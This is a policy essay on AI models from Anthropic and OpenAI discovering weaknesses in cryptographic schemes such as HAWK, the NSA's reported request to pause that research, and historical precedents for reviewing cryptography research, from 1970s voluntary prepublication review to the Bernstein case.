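The warning was confusing. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how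 serious the problem was. Outsiders could not judge this themselves because the algorithms had not been named.

### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request came weeks before the public warnings, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request from the administration in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), but could not establish whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

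According to *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Reuters reported pauses at Google as well as the other two companies. It also reported that the NSA was considering restrictions, including security clearances for sensitive work, limits on AI users' ability to search for weaknesses, and a first look for the agency at significant discoveries. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement had not mentioned a pause.

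If the reports are right, the government improvised something like dual-use review without a published policy. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", but approves of it as proactive and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to do it. Cryptographers at AI companies have no published policy to consult, whereas virologists can read the July 2026 policy and argue that an experiment falls outside it.

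The NSA also has a conflict of interest as a reviewer, because an agency that breaks codes may gain from keeping a weakness secret. Hinchcliffe gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a standard in 2006. Researchers showed publicly in 2007 that it could contain a back door, and NIST moved to withdraw it in 2014, after leaked documents described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography. A review body with members from outside the intelligence agencies would have less of this conflict.

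Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes caution about publishing from limits on research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when defenders need time. But she argues that cryptography gets its strength from open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

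The events of 2026 mostly support her argument, since two companies separately found weaknesses and a person soon matched the HAWK result. Her argument is much stronger against an indefinite halt than against a short pause to secure findings that a spy might steal. An indefinite halt would leave everyone relying on systems that only an adversary was still testing, while a pause of even a few months could help defenders.

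### Voluntary review in the 1970s and 1980s

American officials first worried about academic cryptographers in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how strangers could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Until then, governments had done most advanced work in the field, usually in secret.

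In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, warning that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. The NSA said Meyer had acted alone. At a conference that October, Hellman presented papers for two of his students after Stanford's lawyer advised against letting them speak. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee had tried to patent, but lifted the order after protests.

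Officials also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected publicly. Dual-use policy now also relies on funding to influence research, but it gives scientists written conditions in advance.

The American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group after the NSA asked for a dialogue, and in 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would help with disagreements, and authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research.

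Some researchers took part, but others never sent the agency anything. The system's weakness became obvious in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. The NSA asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor that needed the government's goodwill, agreed. But a reviewer then passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, and the review system had no way to stop him from posting it online.

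### Bernstein and the legal limits of review

The government also had binding export rules, which classed encryption software as a munition. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The department said he did, and he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She later found the licensing rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before publication. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision,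 and allowed no meaningful check by the courts.

But the victory did not set a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the revised rules. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, while accepting that national security can sometimes justify regulating it.

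Justice Department lawyers had already advised the White House in 1978 that applying the arms-export rules to private scientists' cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. However, courts sometimes allow prior restraint. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

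Given these cases, a law that extended dual-use review to private computational research and required scientists to get permission before publishing an algorithm would face a serious constitutional challenge, especially if its wording were as vague as "reasonably anticipated". It would be more likely to survive if it had narrow criteria, short deadlines and prompt appeals. Conditions on grants are easier to defend, although there are limits on the speech restrictions the government can attach to its funding.

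The *Bernstein* reasoning applies less clearly to model weights. Cryptographers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. A developer could still argue that releasing weights communicates something to researchers who study them. A rule requiring tests before training or deployment would raise fewer free speech concerns than a ban on publishing the results, because it would mainly regulate what developers do.

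### No laboratory, and a system that people can replace

The protein designers' main defence, that a design is harmless until a laboratory makes it, does not work in cryptography. An attack can be a computer program, which anyone with the necessary access and computing power can run. Sometimes a result still cannot be used immediately. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The need for computing power limits who could misuse a result, somewhat as the need for laboratory skill does in biology, but an attacker who can rent or steal computing power does not need hands-on training.

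Confirming a result in cryptography is also often safer than in biology, where it may require making something dangerous. Researchers tested the attack on a deliberately weakened version of HAWK, and other specialists could safely check that it worked.

Defenders can also replace vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Green thought the timing of AI's progress could hardly be better, because much of the world was already changing its cryptography. Public health officials can't replace the human immune system, and a new vaccine takes time to develop and distribute.

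Some organisations will be slow to replace vulnerable encryption, and someone who has recorded encrypted messages may be able to read them later, even after the sender has switched to a better system. Early disclosure to defenders is therefore valuable, but it cannot protect every secret already sent.

Cryptographers also routinely attack their own systems to make them safe. NIST had invited people to look for flaws in HAWK before anyone relied on it. A list of prohibited outcomes modelled on American dual-use policy might forbid this work, because a good review should find weaknesses. Dual-use review for cryptography would have to focus on deployed systems and how researchers handle the findings.

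### Who the researcher is when a model finds the result

The HAWK paper has two human authors, Straznickas and Weis (2026), both of Anthropic. But according to the Qtonic team, the public posting credited Mythos Preview with finding the attack "with minimal technical guidance from people". Both descriptions can be fair, because authors also check a result and take responsibility for it. A model cannot sign an attestation to a funding agency or lose a grant, so any workable policy has to make a person or an organisation responsible.

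The person instructing an AI model may not understand its result well enough to judge the dangers. In July, Anthropic also announced an improved attack on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. The attack did not threaten the full version. The key idea emerged over three days in which a researcher sent the model only three substantive messages, mostly urging it to keep looking for something worth publishing. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. Dual-use policy expects the lead scientist to spot a worrying project, but here the lead scientist might need outside experts to explain the project's findings.

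Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview for many purposes, and the HAWK work first became sensitive when someone gave the model the task of attacking that particular signature scheme. As with the MegaSyn and Paraphrase studies, a reviewer could have judged the research plan much more easily than the plan for training the model.

The simpler the instructions a model needs to produce a dangerous result, the more building the model matters. Controlling the user's project may be enough when directing the model takes years of expertise, but when a few words of encouragement will do, much of the danger comes with access to the model itself. By September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had warned that AI-driven mathematics might break public-key encryption, so a developer who trained a more capable model after that could hardly call such a result unforeseeable.

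The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI promised cover both building models and directing them. Tighter security protects the models they have built, and new restrictions on assistance limit what people can direct those models to do. Restricting access to the findings is a third safeguard, and it is still necessary because someone who steals a finished attack can use it without the model or the person who directed it.
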